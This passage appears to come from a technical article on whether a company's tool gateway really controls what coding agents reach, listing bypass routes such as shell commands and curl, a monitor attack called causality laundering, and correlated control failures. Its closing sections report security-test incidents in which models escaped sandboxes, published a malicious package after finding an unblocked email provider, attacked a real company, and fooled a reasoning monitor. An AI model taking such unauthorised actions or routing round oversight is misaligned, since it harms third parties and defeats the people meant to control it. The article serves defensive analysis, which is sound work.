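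If the administrator turns on telemetry export and sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1`, Claude Code also logs the names of the tool servers and tools that people use. These names may reveal a server other than the gateway, although users choose the names of the servers they add.

If a shell command contacts a service without using the company's account, none of these records would identify the service. Fishner argues in *Your MCP Gateway Can't See Most of What Your Agent Does* that coding agents do much of their work through shell commands. The agent may use a service's command-line program, `curl` or a script it has just written, and the agent software records all three as shell commands. Fishner sells a network proxy as the alternative and acknowledges the bias. He doesn't measure how much traffic bypasses tool gateways, but suggests that readers send an agent's traffic through a proxy for a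 day and count the requests. A company can use any proxy that logs requests to get this figure for its own agents.

### How research systems tested the same claim

A company can test its routes more systematically by listing every path and recording a result for each, as the author of *Governed MCP* did for a purpose-built operating system. The July 2026 revision, which withdrew the earlier claim of 123 fully mediated paths, counts 59:

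| Kind of path | Total | Passes the gateway | Needs no check | Reaches a resource without a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions offered to agent programs | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower-level system calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The test harness ran a trial request for each MCP tool through the gateway's checks. It also confirmed that the gateway denied a dangerous request. An administrator would learn little from a summary such as "43 of 59 paths checked". Ten of the other paths need no check, but any one of the six unchecked system calls, which include `fetch` and `send_msg`, might be enough for a bypass. The count also excludes flaws in the operating system's kernel and in the component that isolates agent programs.

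Another method is to open a bypass deliberately. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a prototype in which every outside action needs a single-use permit, checked by the component that carries out the action immediately before it does so. The prototype stopped all 2,560 attacks in its test suite and completed all 700 harmless tasks. As a negative control, Zheng and Yang added a direct path that skipped the permit check. The harmful action went ahead, although every check on the normal path still worked.

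Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, also tried one example of each of 128 combinations of fault and setting. When mediation was incomplete, 24 of the 128 succeeded, the same number as when they removed any other single protection. They designed the faults themselves and used no language model, so these figures don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

They advise testing whether an effect is reachable, as well as whether the registered tools behave correctly. For the error-reporting service, the tester could choose one effect, such as closing a report, and try to produce it through a script, a browser, a connector and the service's own command-line program. The company can also copy the negative control by opening a direct route on a test machine and checking whether the log comparison detects it.

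Chinaei instead requires that a deployment have no other paths, so the experiments test only how the monitor handles the calls it receives.

One of those experiments shows how an attack can continue after a denied call. An agent following planted instructions asks to read a protected password file, and the monitor refuses. The agent then sends an email stating that the file exists. The email contains nothing from the file, so a check that only tracks copied data lets it through. Chinaei calls this causality laundering. To counter it, the monitor records the denial and blocks the next tool call because the denial may have influenced that call.

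The monitor stopped this attack and two others that a simpler version missed, but Chinaei built all three attacks by hand and didn't test the system with a language model. The rule can also block a harmless call that follows a denial, or miss a leak that comes several steps later. If the agent sent the same message with a shell command, the monitor wouldn't receive it.

### Six routes and four parties in one configuration

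Whether a route is closed depends on the whole configuration and on who is using it. Suppose a company has the following arrangement:

- Developers use Claude Code in a terminal on company laptops. Device management delivers the policy, and `managed-mcp.json` contains only the gateway.
- The sandbox lets shell commands reach only the company's own package mirror and code host. No developer has excluded a command from it.
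- Managed permission rules turn off the web tools and stop the agent's file tools from changing Claude Code's settings. Hooks and computer use are off, and plugins can come only from the company's marketplace.
- The tool gateway is the only connector that people can use in the company's Claude account.
- All laptop traffic passes through an inspecting proxy, including at home. The proxy permits ordinary websites, blocks MCP requests to any host except the gateway, and applies tenant restrictions to Claude accounts.
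- The company doesn't use application control, so developers can run other programs.

The table covers an agent's attempt to reach an outside service that the company doesn't administer, such as a file store where the developer has a personal account. "Passes the gateway" means a call by that route has to go through the gateway, which can allow or refuse it. The agent in the last column runs in the account of a developer without administrator rights.

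| Route | Careless developer | Determined developer without administrator rights | Developer with administrator rights or an unmanaged device | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote tool server added to the client | Blocked by `managed-mcp.json` | Blocked by `managed-mcp.json` | Open | Blocked by `managed-mcp.json` |
| Local tool server | Blocked by `managed-mcp.json` | Blocked by `managed-mcp.json` | Open | Blocked by `managed-mcp.json` |
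| Shell command or script | Blocked by the sandbox | Open, because the developer can exclude commands from the sandbox | Open | Blocked by the sandbox |
| Built-in tool or plugin | Blocked by permission rules and the marketplace list | Blocked by permission rules and the marketplace list | Open | Blocked by permission rules and the marketplace list |
| Provider-run connector | Passes the gateway, the only connector available | Passes the gateway; tenant restrictions block personal Claude accounts | Open, through a personal account | Passes the gateway, the only connector available |
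| Another client or device | Open, because the proxy blocks only MCP requests | Open, because the proxy blocks only MCP requests | Open | Blocked by the sandbox, which covers programs the agent starts |

Nine of the 24 entries are open, six of them in the column for administrator rights and unmanaged devices. The agent's column has no open entries, but this depends on the sandbox working correctly and on what the developer does. If a developer excludes `docker compose *` from the sandbox for a legitimate reason, the agent can use the same exclusion, and its entry for shell commands becomes open.

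The results are much better for the company's own account at a service that accepts requests only from the gateway. If nobody can sign in to that service directly, all nine open entries become blocked. Administrator rights on a laptop don't give the developer or the agent the gateway's credential, but they still let someone send company files already on the laptop to a different service.

### Why the layers' failure rates don't multiply

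You can multiply the controls' miss rates to estimate how many bypass attempts get past all of them only if the controls fail independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that the client rule, the sandbox and the network proxy each miss 10% of attempts. If their failures were independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attempts would get past all three.

Now suppose that 5% of attempts come from people with administrator rights, who can turn off all three. The probability becomes 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001), or about 5.1%. That is roughly 50 times the first estimate, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause.

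Adding a fourth control on the laptop with the same weakness would reduce the total only to about 5.0%. Halving the share of attempts that come from people with administrator rights would reduce it to about 2.6%. The company therefore gains more by removing a cause that several controls share than by adding another control that depends on it. Administrator rights aren't the only such cause:

| Single cause | Controls it can defeat | Controls that remain |
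|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights on the laptop | Client rule, sandbox policy, and the software that sends traffic to the proxy | The service's own check |
| An exemption from TLS inspection that covers tool servers and Claude | Detection of MCP requests, and tenant restrictions | Client rule and sandbox |
| A managed rule that lets the web-fetching tool read a site | The limits on the web tool and on shell commands, for that site | The network proxy, if it blocks the site |
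| A higher-ranked policy source that contains only an unrelated preference | Most sandbox settings and the permission rules in the lower source | `managed-mcp.json` |

Two controls can also fail together because both rely on the same misleading information. In the most serious of the security-test incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that its surroundings were a simulation. Anthropic found that a monitor designed to review this reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident because it also accepted the model's claim. The cyber classifiers that Anthropic ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents the company disclosed in July, and Claude Code's auto-mode classifiers would have blocked two of them.

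Controls with no shared weakness can still leave a gap between them. When Zheng and Yang combined a policy gateway with a check on the final action, 65.6% of their attacks succeeded. Each check worked as intended, but neither confirmed that the approved request was the one that reached the final step. Overlap between checks can also make up for a missing one. When Zheng and Yang removed one check on the agent's authority, no additional attacks succeeded, because other checks rejected the same changes.

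### Whether a higher cost of bypass is enough

A company might accept some open routes because using them takes effort. Most unapproved tool use is probably careless, because adding a tool is easy, and a clear error message with an approved replacement may be enough to stop it. The company can check its logs to see whether the people behind the unexplained requests stop once they have a replacement. If they do, carelessness was probably the cause.

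A careless person may still be running a persistent agent. Fishner gives an illustrative example of a developer who approves every action on the first day and, by the third month, lets the agent work all weekend with permission checks off. It shows how small conveniences can shift decisions from the person to the agent. Fishner also argues that a coding agent is likely to look for a workaround when a tool fails, so a gateway outage may itself cause a bypass.

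His remedy is to keep real credentials only in the network proxy, so that a direct request fails at the service. Direct requests can still succeed with older tokens or at services that need no credential, as they can when only the tool gateway holds credentials.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of the four security-test incidents gives some evidence of how persistent a model can be. In each test, a model had to find a secret on a fictional company's machine. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. The models ran without the cyberattack safeguards in Anthropic's released products, and their instructions didn't define which systems they could attack.

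Mythos 5 tried to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and needed an email address to register. It first looked for a way to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked and published the package. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, which leaves time to get around a registration requirement that might deter a person in a hurry.

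Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A gateway's error message could therefore state that the company doesn't permit the action by any route, instead of reporting only that the call failed. Mythos 5 was harder to stop, stopping only when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

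Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test.

These incidents don't show how often an ordinary coding agent would bypass a tool gateway. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and found that the models never pursued anything beyond their assigned exercise. It also believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

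But misconfiguration doesn't explain every case. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test where the model had internet access by design. An outside tester also observed Mythos 5.1 exploiting a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated low severity.

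Newer models appear less likely to escape their sandboxes. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 was less prone to do so in controlled tests (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). The result also matters for people who can't use Mythos, because the generally available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

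Controlled tests don't measure how often escapes occur in everyday work, and even a low rate can matter when a company runs many agents. If each of 100 tasks independently had a 1% chance of an escape (an invented figure), the probability of at least one escape would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Friction is therefore a reasonable control for careless developers but a weak one for agents, which can try other routes with little effort. A company could leave an inconvenient route open to people and monitor its use, but it should run unattended agents on machines where that route is blocked and where they can't read the developer's personal tokens.
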